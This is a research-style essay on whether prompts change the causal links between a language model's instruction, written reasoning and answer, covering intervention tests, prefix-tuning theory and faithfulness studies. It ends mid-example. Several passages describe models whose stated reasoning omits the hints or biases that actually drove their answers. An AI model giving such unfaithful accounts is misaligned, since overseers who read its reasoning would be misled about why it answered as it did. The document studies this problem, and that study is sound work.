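# Can prompting change the causal structure of a language model's reasoning?

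## Prompt, reasoning and answer as a causal graph

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, based on the text before it. When asked a question, it often writes out some steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought; a plainer name is reasoning text. The answer sometimes comes from these steps. But the question and its instructions are still part of the input when the model produces the answer, so the answer may depend directly on them and only a little on the steps, even if it appears to come from the steps.

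In an invented example, a user asks a model for 347 + 285. The model writes that 7 + 5 makes 12, so it puts 2 in the ones place and carries 1. It then writes that 4 + 8 makes 12, leaving out the carried 1, so it puts 2 in the tens place and carries 1. Finally, it writes that 3 + 2 + 1 makes 6. These digits give 622, but the last line of the output gives the correct sum, 632. The model therefore did not produce its answer just by collecting the digits from its working.

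Mismatches like this can be very common. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave six-digit additions to two OpenAI models from 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the right total after wrong working in 64.8% of the sums, and GPT-4 did so in 74.4%. They judged the working by comparing it with a standard set of equations, so they may have counted an unusual but sound layout as wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo also showed the opposite mismatch on three-digit multiplications, giving a wrong product after correct working 44% of the time.

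The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. Besides the question, it may include an instruction, such as a request to work step by step, and few-shot examples, which are sample questions with worked answers that the user puts before the real question. Rewriting any of this is a prompt-level intervention, which changes the input but not the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Worked examples might make the model's answer depend on its written reasoning, or they might only make the reasoning tidier and the answer more often correct, while the answer still comes from something other than that reasoning.

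### Editing a transcript instead of reading it

Reading transcripts will not show which of these happened. Suppose that, across a thousand sums, right working mostly goes with right totals. Easy sums would produce that correlation even if the working had no influence on the total, because both tend to be right when the sum is easy. Bao and colleagues make the general point that different causal structures can produce the same observations and can be distinguished only by intervening. The reasoning comes before the answer, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this order does not mean the reasoning causes the answer.

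An experimenter intervenes by setting one part of the transcript by hand and holding the rest fixed. In the sum above, the experimenter could overwrite the tens step so that the working leads to 642, then have the model produce only the final total. An intervention is usually written do(X). In the standard account, given in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), do(X) cuts every causal arrow into the variable that the experimenter sets. The prompt did not produce the altered step, so if the total changes, the edit to the reasoning text caused the change.

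*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to edit a model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The edits were as small as possible, such as a negation or a swapped word. If the edited text stated the new answer, the model could copy it without using the reasoning steps.

Averaged over many questions, the result is an average treatment effect:

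$$\text{ATE} = E(Y \mid do(X)) - E(Y)$$

Here Y is usually accuracy, so an effect of −0.4 means that damaging the reasoning cost the model 40 percentage points.

### The four patterns

The graph has three variables: the instruction (Z), the reasoning text (X) and the answer (Y). An arrow from one to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. Because the model writes from left to right, three arrows are possible: from instruction to reasoning, from reasoning to answer, and from instruction straight to answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write the same thing as a product of probabilities:

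$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

The z in the last factor represents the instruction's direct effect on the answer. If removing z makes no difference, so that $p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning.

Bao and colleagues sort models into four patterns according to which arrows reach the answer. Each pattern makes a prediction about the invented sum.

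| Pattern | Arrows | Edit the working to give 642, keep the prompt | Add a wrong hint to the prompt, keep the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Z → X → Y | Total moves to 642 | Total stays |
| Common cause | Z → X and Z → Y | Total stays | Total moves toward the hint |
| Full connection | Z → X → Y and Z → Y | Total moves at least sometimes | Total moves at least sometimes |
| Isolation | None into Y | Total stays | Total stays |

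The table also shows that editing the reasoning is not enough to distinguish a causal chain from full connection. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes reasoning models (models trained to write long reasoning before answering) as typically carrying an error planted early in their reasoning through to the end. Either structure would produce this result, so a test must also change the prompt to tell them apart.

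The causal chain is the ideal in most of this literature. Under a common cause, the reasoning is closer to an explanation of an answer that the prompt has already fixed. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) deliberately produced the extreme case by adding the correct answer to each prompt, asking for "plausible reasoning" leading to it, and training a model on the result. The reasoning in that training data was identical to the text used for an ordinary model, although it now justified a given answer instead of deriving one. This is a good reason not to judge the causal pattern from the prose.

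A language model's architecture produces a fully connected graph by default. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that every language model is fully connected to some extent, and they use statistical significance to decide which arrows to draw. So "causal chain" in a results table means that the direct arrow from prompt to answer was too weak to detect in that sample, though it may still exist.

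Bao and colleagues use "instruction" to mean only the wording around the question. They vary that wording and hold the question constant, so under isolation the answer still comes from the question or from chance. Fu and colleagues interpret this pattern as memorised answers. One of Wang and colleagues' tests instead keeps the reasoning and swaps the question. A model that uses its reasoning but also recalculates the answer from the question could therefore count as a causal chain under Bao and colleagues' definition but not under Wang and colleagues'.

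When both arrows are present, the prompt has a direct effect on the answer, which bypasses the reasoning, and a mediated effect, which passes through it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a hint to measure each effect. To measure the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the mediated effect, they leave the hint out of the prompt but insert the reasoning the model wrote with it. In both cases, they record how much the probability of the answer the hint suggests changes.

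### Where the question came from

Two studies from 2023 started this line of work. The models they tested are long out of date, so their numbers should not be used to describe current systems.

The first is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, who added biases to prompts. For instance, they suggested a wrong answer or, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes, reordered the options of a multiple-choice question. The answers shifted with the bias, but the written reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention it. This cast doubt on the faithfulness of reasoning, the degree to which it produced the answer, when prompts are deliberately biased.

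Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests with ordinary prompts. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. On three school-science tests, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. When they instead planted a mistake in one step and let the model continue from there, the tests ranked in nearly the same order. Damaging the reasoning often left the answer unchanged, but how often depended heavily on the task. Some of these unchanged answers are unsurprising, because the model scored 96% on the easiest science test with or without reasoning.

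Later figures vary just as widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases, and a 2026 result by Young in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that faithfulness depends on the combination of the model, the task and the form of the reasoning.

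Another objection to the hint test is that a hint can influence a model's reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the familiar result on three small open models. When a hint flipped the answer, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention it. They then measured the mediated effect of texts like these. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on every task. The direct effect was often about as large, which suggests full connection rather than a pure common cause, though I would not rely on the exact size.

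The automatic judge used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, so some texts counted as not mentioning the hint may in fact have mentioned it.

### Three things a changed structure can mean

The claim that a prompt "changed the structure of the model's reasoning" can mean that it changed the strength of the links between the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer, which are the arrows in the graph. For example, editing the written reasoning might have no effect on the answer under the old prompt but change it under the new one. Researchers can test this kind of claim by editing transcripts.

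It can also mean that different components inside the network produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows how much the internal computation can differ from the model's written explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found two parallel paths for 36 + 59, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1. Testing a claim about components requires intervening on the network's internal values. When researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from Austin to Sacramento. A new prompt could change which components the model uses without changing any arrow between prompt, reasoning and answer.

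An improvement from prompting can also mean that the model gained an ability it had lacked. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes worked examples, and the phrase "Let's think step by step", as unlocking latent reasoning capabilities. The word "latent" implies that the model already had the ability. Showing that it gained a new one would require evidence that no other prompt could have drawn out the same performance, and a better score under one prompt doesn't provide that evidence.

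We can't settle even the claim about links from accuracy alone. The figures below are invented and describe one model answering the same multiplication problems under three prompts.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Answers that change when the working is edited | Answers that change when a wrong hint is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Question with a times table | 80% | 50% | 20% |
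| Question with worked examples | 60% | 85% | 5% |

The times table removes slips from the working, which raises accuracy by 20 points, but the answer depends on the working exactly as much as before. With the worked examples, the answer now follows the working closely and the hint mostly doesn't affect it, but the working contains enough mistakes that accuracy doesn't change.

A tighter link between reasoning and answer can even reduce accuracy. GPT-4 correctly answered nearly all of Bao and colleagues' six-digit addition problems, but its working was correct in only about a quarter of them. If its answers had followed from its working, most of them would have been wrong.

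Something close to the times-table row has happened in practice, though through training rather than prompting. Fu and colleagues compared two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, one tuned to follow instructions and the other trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.76 for the first and 0.84 for the second. Each model showed a causal chain on three of six tasks, but only one task, a logic test called FOLIO, showed a causal chain in both models.

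## What a prompt can change while the weights stay fixed

A trained language model is a fixed function determined by its weights. Its input is all the text so far, and its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A prompt, even one with worked examples, changes the input but not the weights, so in one sense no prompt can change the causal structure of the model's reasoning.

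A fixed function can still depend on different parts of its input in different cases. For example, a program might receive a prompt, a question and some notes. If the prompt contains the phrase "use the notes", the program copies its answer from the notes. Otherwise it works out the answer from the question.

| Prompt | Question | Notes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the notes" | 6 × 7 | 48 | 48 |
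| "Use the notes" | 6 × 9 | 48 | 48 |
| "Use the notes" | 6 × 7 | 50 | 50 |
| Phrase missing | 6 × 7 | 48 | 42 |
| Phrase missing | 6 × 9 | 48 | 54 |
| Phrase missing | 6 × 7 | 50 | 42 |

The program is the same in all six rows. Its full causal graph has arrows into the answer from the prompt, the question and the notes. But changing the question doesn't affect the answer when the phrase is in the prompt, and changing the notes doesn't affect it when the phrase is missing.

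The technical name for this is context-specific independence. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, gave it a formal definition. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables a probability depends on, and they pointed out that it can't display an independence that holds only for certain values of some variable. A context, as *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) defines it, assigns one value to each of a chosen set of variables. For the program, let Y be the answer, X the notes, Q the question and c the context in which the phrase is missing. Then

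$$P(Y \mid X, Q, c) = P(Y \mid Q, c)$$

for every combination of notes and question that can occur in that context. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) describes the influence of the arrow as vanishing in the context, and adds that other independencies may follow. If the notes don't matter, for instance, then neither does anything that affects the answer only through the notes, such as who wrote them.

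If the notes are replaced with a model's own reasoning text, a prompt could make the answer depend on the reasoning when it otherwise would not, without changing any weights. In this sense, a prompt might turn a common cause into a causal chain. The pattern is then a property of a model together with a range of prompts, since distinguishing a causal chain from full connection requires varying the prompt as well as the reasoning.

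### How a prompt rescales attention

Whether a real network can switch like this depends on how a prompt affects its computation. Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention assigns weights, for each position in the text, to that position and all earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of the information there. A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately.

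*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses prefix-tuning, in which an optimiser chooses vectors to insert at the front of every layer. A soft prompt is weaker because it inserts such vectors only at the input. An ordinary prompt is weaker still because its vectors must be those of actual tokens. A prefix can do anything an ordinary prompt can, so any limit on prefixes also applies to prompts.

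The attention weights come from scores. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position i gives to position j, the weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

Suppose that $e^{s}$ is 6, 3 and 1 for three tokens. The sum is 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Now put one prefix vector in front, at position 0, with a value of 10. The three numerators stay at 6, 3 and 1, but the sum is now 20. The prefix gets a weight of 0.5, and the tokens get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratios are still 6 to 3 to 1. In general, writing A′ for the weights with the prefix in place,

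$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0})$$

The output of the attention step changes in an equally simple way. If $t_i$ was the old output at position i, and $v_0$ is the information at the prefix position, the new output is

$$t'_i = A'_{i0}\, v_0 + (1 - A'_{i0})\, t_i$$

The prefix therefore pulls every position toward the same vector, $v_0$. The content affects the strength of the pull but not its direction. A longer prefix provides more directions, though Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly used them. They also checked the derivation on LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, and found that a prefix in the first layer left the relative attention over the rest of the text unchanged.

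Few-shot examples placed before a question can't alter how a first-layer attention head (one of several attention mechanisms working in parallel) divides its attention between the question and the steps the model has written. If the head gives the question twice as much weight as the steps when there are no examples, it still does when examples are added. An instruction placed after the question is a harder case, because in deeper layers the instruction's vectors depend on the question. Petrov and colleagues left open whether this dependence gives the instruction more power.

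A one-layer, one-head transformer trained to sort ten digits in ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. When a one-vector prefix was used to try to make it sort in descending order, its accuracy was 0%, while retraining the weights gave 85%. The network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

A network that had learned several tasks gave a very different result. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one and add two, with nothing in the input to show which task applied. It got each task right about a quarter of the time without a prefix, and between 90% and 98% of the time with a prefix suited to that task. They think the attention step computes all four solutions in parallel, and the constant shift added by the prefix then makes the MLP favor one of them. If so,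 this real network works like the invented program, with the prefix selecting among computations already learned in training.

### Why later layers can differ

The fixed ratios hold only while the vectors entering a layer are the same with and without the prompt. That is true of the first layer. But the first layer's outputs have moved toward $v_0$, and they are the second layer's inputs. Petrov and colleagues followed this through for two attention layers with nothing in between. Leaving out a constant factor, the score in the second layer becomes

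$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\, v_0^\top H v_0 + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\, t_i^\top H v_0 + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, v_0^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, t_i^\top H t_j$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that position i gave to the prefix in the first layer, and H is the fixed matrix that the second layer uses to compare positions. The part containing $t_i^\top H t_j$ is the original score, scaled down. The part containing $v_0^\top H t_j$ is new, and it varies with the token at position j, so it can favour some tokens over others. If we ignore the other changes and suppose that this part adds about 1.8 to the score of the last of the three tokens above, that token's value rises from 1 to 6. The weights become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so they no longer keep their original ratios.

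Each new part still depends on the content of only one position, and the prompt can only scale the part that compares the contents of two positions, whereas retraining can change H itself. But a part that depends on one position may be enough for a switch. If the vectors in a deeper layer mark which tokens belong to the written working, a prompt could in principle raise the scores of all those tokens together, and the answer would draw more on the working and less on the question.

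Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that the attention argument applies to shallow transformers but not to deep ones. They trained prefixes for two open models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and examined attention in the final layer. They excluded the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining attention weights to sum to one, so that scaling them all down equally would make no difference. The attention patterns still changed markedly. They also compared the Qwen model's internal vectors at layer 18 with and without a prefix, using a similarity index on which 1 means no difference. The similarity was 0.88 for a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 for 32 and 0.80 for 64.

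The attention maps come from only two test inputs, and the similarity index measures a layer's outputs, which the study treats as a close proxy for attention. Still, the finding is what we would expect from the two-layer derivation, and it is consistent with the single-layer result. It is evidence against a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from Petrov and colleagues, that prompts can't change what a deep model attends to. But the study used optimised vectors inserted at every layer, so the figures don't show how much an ordinary prompt changes attention.

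### Networks built to follow any prompt

Some theorems seem to show that changing only the prompt can make a transformer compute almost any function. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any chosen margin of error, there is a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate every sequence-to-sequence function whose output changes no faster than a set rate. The proof divides the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite list of functions. It then assigns each function its own prompt and constructs a transformer that uses the prompt to look up the function.

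Other constructions are smaller or less conventional. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses only eight layers and short prompts, but needs a special activation function in the first layer. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, reports a proof that needs only one attention head, with a depth that grows in line with the length of the sequence. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt.

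Hsu and Lai's result helps explain the others. Their prompted network imitates a standard statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values, with nearby ones counting for more. The random weights contain no information about the target function, so the prompt has to supply all of it. Even a network that has learned nothing can be universal in this sense, so this universality is no evidence about which behaviours a trained model has available.

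This power of soft prompts does not carry over to prompts written in words. Petrov and colleagues show this by counting the possible rules for answering one-token questions with one-token answers. A vocabulary of V tokens allows $V^V$ such rules, but a one-token prompt can select at most V of them. A ten-token vocabulary therefore gives ten prompts for ten billion rules. A soft prompt made of a single vector can select any of the rules because its real numbers can encode the whole table of answers, at least in a network built to read it. A proof that soft prompts can do something may therefore not hold for ordinary text, although proofs of their limits do.

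### Tasks that no prompt can reach

When the weights are fixed, even very simple tasks can be impossible to achieve by prompting. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved that for a one-layer transformer, under fairly mild conditions, there are two examples that no single soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce both of. Because both examples end in the same token, the attention formula implies that the prompt shifts the output at that token in the same direction in both. If the two correct outputs require incompatible shifts, a longer prompt doesn't help. In their experiments, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while retraining the MLP brought it almost to zero.

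The paper also has a result for deeper networks, but it needs a stronger condition. If no layer can magnify differences between its inputs, in a precise sense, then two different inputs can never give the same output, so no prompt could teach the network a task in which different inputs share an output. The bound on how much the attention layers can magnify differences depends on the size of the prompt's vectors. In the paper's experiment tuning a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, those vectors kept growing until the training loss levelled off. The theorem doesn't establish that trained language models meet the condition.

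In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied which tasks a prompt can select, given what the network saw in training. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with its own bias, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A network trained well on such data behaves like an ideal Bayesian predictor, which starts with every bias equally likely and updates after each flip. Extra flips prepended as a prompt act as additional evidence about the bias.

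Genewein and colleagues found that with a soft prompt of six vectors, the network predicted a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as any predictor could. They then set a target with two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, each used for half the sequences. No prompt reached the best possible performance on this target, even with a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but some methods that changed the weights did.

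Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and the first ten flips give six heads and four tails. The coin is probably the 0.8 one, and the next flip has a 76% chance of heads. The ideal predictor for coins with uniformly random biases gives 58%. Putting six extra heads at the start of the prompt raises its prediction to 72%, which is much closer. But if the ten flips give four heads and six tails instead, the correct figure is 24%, and the predictor with the six extra heads gives 61%. Extra flips in the prompt can only concentrate this predictor's probability around one bias, while the task requires the probability to be split between two.

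The obstacle comes from the training data, and Genewein and colleagues list exceptions. If the predictor's prior covers just two coins, or a range of biases with a gap in the middle, a balanced prompt can leave both possibilities open. They also show that a prompt can make an idealised predictor covering every computable process approximate any computable target, though the prompt may have to be very long. The networks in the coin experiments could read only heads and tails, whereas a language model can read a sentence describing the two coins, so the result doesn't mean a language model would fail at this task.

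### Ordinary text and trained models

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves a limit on prompts made of ordinary tokens. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers if prompt length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. This doesn't conflict with the universality theorems, which rely on soft prompts or specially constructed networks.

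Yu and colleagues also study the prompt's direct effect, which is the difference between the network's output with and without the prompt when the question and the text written so far stay the same. They prove that this effect shrinks as the written text grows much longer than the prompt. A long enough stretch of reasoning should therefore weaken the direct arrow from instruction to answer in the causal graph, as a causal chain requires. It doesn't weaken the arrow from the question, which stays in the input throughout.

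The other result is that when the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the network gives an answer almost the same probability after two different questions, if they have the same length and the same last token. This is a proved case of a causal arrow nearly vanishing in a context, but the arrow runs from the question to the answer, and users seldom want to lose that dependence. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in trained prefixes, where a long prefix can overwhelm the input and a long input can weaken the prefix's effect.

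Both results are about what happens as lengths grow without limit. The length at which they start to apply depends on the network, and the theorems don't give it in tokens. A trained model can put heavy weight on one short instruction thousands of tokens back. The proofs don't show that eight worked examples are too many or that a page of reasoning is enough.

For a trained model reading ordinary text, the theorems leave open whether a prompt can make the answer depend on the reasoning. That depends largely on what the model learned in training. Written material includes solutions whose last line follows from the working, and justifications written for a conclusion the writer already held. A model trained on both may have learned to produce both, and a prompt could then select one, as the prefixes did in the four-task network. If training left no such alternative, a prompt would have to build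 one from other skills. Petrov and colleagues found that this is sometimes possible. With a prefix, a 40-layer network sorted digits and then added one to each, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. On a counting task that needed a new skill, the highest accuracy with a prefix was 1%.

In 2023, "When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?" stated that prompting and related methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". The later version, which Genewein and colleagues quote, says they "may not be able to". The weaker wording fits the evidence better because the experiments used small networks and, as Genewein and colleagues note, it is hard to say what would count as a new task for a frontier model.

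Showing that no suitable prompt exists is also hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some prompt of limited length gets a given transformer to a given level of performance is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Particular cases may be much easier. But if researchers try fifty prompts and the answer does not depend on the reasoning under any of them, another prompt might still make it do so.

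## Measuring which links are active

Bao and colleagues test one link at a time to find out which are active in a trained model. They alter the reasoning while holding the instruction fixed, then alter the instruction while holding the reasoning fixed. If accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, they count the link from the altered part to the answer as active. They don't test the link from the instruction to the reasoning.

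### Altering one part at a time

The tests cover three mathematical and three logical tasks. The mathematical tasks, with 500 items each, are adding six-digit numbers, multiplying three-digit numbers, and solving grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The logical tasks are ProofWriter (600 items) and FOLIO (204), which involve judging whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and LogiQA (600), which consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

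The researchers damaged the model's written reasoning by replacing its numbers with random digits or, in the logic tasks, by negating the last third of its statements. They perfected it by substituting a correct worked solution, which they had for every task except FOLIO and LogiQA. If the answer comes from the reasoning, damage should lower accuracy and a correct solution should raise it.

They also altered the instruction in two ways. In one, GPT-4 rewrote it for a different role, such as a chef who had to treat the problem as a recipe. In the other, they added a bias such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In arithmetic, the wrong answer was the right one with a digit changed. They ran both tests with the model's own reasoning in place, and again with perfect reasoning where they had it.

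The two average treatment effects are

$$\text{ATE}_X = E(Y \mid Z, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z)$$

$$\text{ATE}_Z = E(Y \mid X, do(Z)) - E(Y \mid X)$$

where, as before, Z is the instruction, X the reasoning and Y the accuracy of the answer.

A small effect could be noise, so Bao and colleagues apply McNemar's test, which compares paired results on the same items. Suppose that damaging the reasoning in 500 items turns 60 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. The average treatment effect is (20 − 60)/500 = −0.08. The test ignores the 420 items that stayed right or stayed wrong, and asks whether a 60–20 split is plausible if both directions are equally likely:

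$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20$$

Bao and colleagues use a 1% significance cutoff. If there were no effect, a value above about 6.6 would occur less than 1% of the time, and the 60–20 split gives a value well above that.

If 240 answers had turned wrong and 200 right, the effect would still be −0.08, but the statistic would be only 3.6, too low for an arrow, even though the damage would have changed 440 of the 500 answers. A test based on accuracy can therefore miss a strong influence that pushes answers in both directions. It also misses every change from one wrong answer to another.

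### What GPT-3.5's answers depended on

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo with no worked examples in the prompt. The instruction effects were measured with the model's own reasoning in place. An asterisk marks an effect that passed the test.

| Task | Starting accuracy | Damaged reasoning | Perfect reasoning | Reworded instruction | Biased instruction | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
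| Addition | 0.782 | −0.018 | −0.014 | −0.250* | −0.554* | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 0.454 | −0.454* | +0.184* | +0.034 | −0.042 | Full connection |
| GSM8K | 0.742 | −0.724* | +0.258* | 0.000 | +0.004 | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter | 0.520 | −0.093* | +0.257* | −0.003 | −0.017* | Full connection |
| FOLIO | 0.588 | −0.093* | Not tested | −0.010 | −0.025 | Causal chain |
| LogiQA | 0.480 | −0.040* | Not tested | −0.007 | −0.047* | Full connection |

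Addition and GSM8K gave nearly opposite results. In Addition, a wrong suggestion in the instruction cut accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8%, while damaged reasoning barely changed it. Even when GPT-3.5 was given perfect reasoning, adding the wrong suggestion cut its accuracy from 77% to 20%. In GSM8K, damaged reasoning cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and perfect reasoning raised it to 100%, while the wrong suggestion made almost no difference.

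One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 didn't need the working in Addition. Without written steps, it got 96% of the six-digit sums right, but only 30% of the GSM8K problems. Multiplication fits this explanation less well. The model got 54% of the products right without steps, more than with them, yet it still followed its working when it wrote steps, since damaging them brought its accuracy down to zero.

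For multiplication, the arrow from instruction to answer rests on only one of four tests. In that test, the model was given perfect working, and a biased instruction lowered its accuracy from 0.642 to 0.488. Neither change to the instruction had a significant effect when the model used its own reasoning.

The results also depend on how the reasoning is damaged. Bao and colleagues found no significant effect from negating the beginning or middle of the reasoning, so they negated the end. They also tried swapping names and shuffling the steps, but dropped those edits because the model then tended to start a new line of reasoning. These choices are sensible for finding out whether any dependence exists, but they make the results a poor guide to how much the answer depends on a typical step.

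GPT-4 reworded the prompt under instructions to change the role, alter the sentence structure and "add more interference to the prompt". The 25-point loss in Addition may therefore partly reflect a more confusing instruction, not just different wording.

### Comparing effects across models

A model's starting accuracy limits how much accuracy it can lose. If the same damage takes one model from 0.9 to zero and another from 0.7 to zero, the average treatment effects are −0.9 and −0.7, even though both models lost every correct answer. Fu and colleagues therefore divide the drop in accuracy by the largest drop possible, which in practice is the starting accuracy. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.724 on GSM8K becomes 0.724/0.742, or 97.6%, and its loss of 0.040 on LogiQA becomes 8.3%.

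They warn that these percentages are comparable across models but not across kinds of intervention. The relative effect was 97.6% for damaged reasoning on GSM8K and 70.8% for a biased instruction on Addition, but this doesn't show that the first link is stronger, because a subtler bias or milder damage would have given different figures.

The relative effect is also unreliable when a model's initial accuracy is near zero. Mistral-7B, an open model, got one of 500 sums right when prompted with four worked examples. A biased instruction made that answer wrong too, which counts as a relative effect of 100%. The effect wasn't statistically significant, but Fu and colleagues included it in the model's six-task average of 36.9%. Without the Addition task, the average would be about 24%. On multiple-choice tasks, zero may be the wrong estimate of how far accuracy could fall, because a model that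 guesses at random among four options still scores about 25%.

Reasoning models first write a long stretch of thinking, then a shorter set of steps for the user. Fu and colleagues damaged each part separately. For DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, damaging the thinking lowered accuracy on Multiplication from 0.990 to 0.988, while damaging the steps lowered it to 0.652. The thinking may still have influenced the answer through the steps, because the researchers left the steps intact when they damaged the thinking, and the model had written those steps with its original thinking available. Their test measures only the thinking's direct effect on the answer.

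### Cutting the reasoning short and planting a mistake

In the truncation and planted-mistake tests described earlier, Lanham and colleagues recorded whether the answer changed rather than whether accuracy fell, so a change from one wrong answer to another counts.

The truncation test used 100 sampled reasoning texts per question, averaging four sentences each, and plotted how often the answer after each cut matched the final one. The score is the area above that curve. It is zero if the model always gives its final answer without any of the reasoning, and higher if the model needs more of the reasoning to reach that answer. The score was 0.44 on AQuA, the algebra test, and 0.02 on the easiest science test.

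For the planted-mistake test, a second model wrote the errors. In one problem, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population has at least four. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model correctly calculated 6% from the changed figure. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

The test correctly recorded a changed answer. But 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was, so if the model had chosen the nearest option, it would have returned to its original answer. The test would then have recorded that the reasoning had no influence, even though the model had followed the planted error exactly.

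A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy or even lowers it, so these scores don't simply measure whether reasoning helps. On LogiQA, writing out reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest score on both tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, but planted mistakes affected the answer more than they did in five other tasks.

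Truncation and planted mistakes also measure different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes truncation as a test of whether the model needs its reasoning, and planted mistakes as a test of whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. The two tests can give different results. In multiplication, for example, GPT-3.5 often didn't need its working but followed it when it was wrong.

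As a check, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the planted mistakes probably changed answers because of their content, not merely because someone had edited the text.

### Tracing a hint through the reasoning

Damaging a model's written reasoning shows whether its answer depends on that text. It doesn't show how much of a prompt's effect on the answer comes through the reasoning, because the model didn't write the damaged version in response to a prompt. Measuring that requires reasoning the model wrote in response to the changed prompt.

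The hint experiment by Zaman and Srivastava, described earlier, uses such reasoning. Let x be the question, $x_h$ the question with a hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning written with it. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, the direct and mediated effects, known formally as the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE), are averages over questions:

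$$\text{NDE} = E[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)]$$

$$\text{NIE} = E[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

Here are some invented probabilities for one question.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hint in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.90 |

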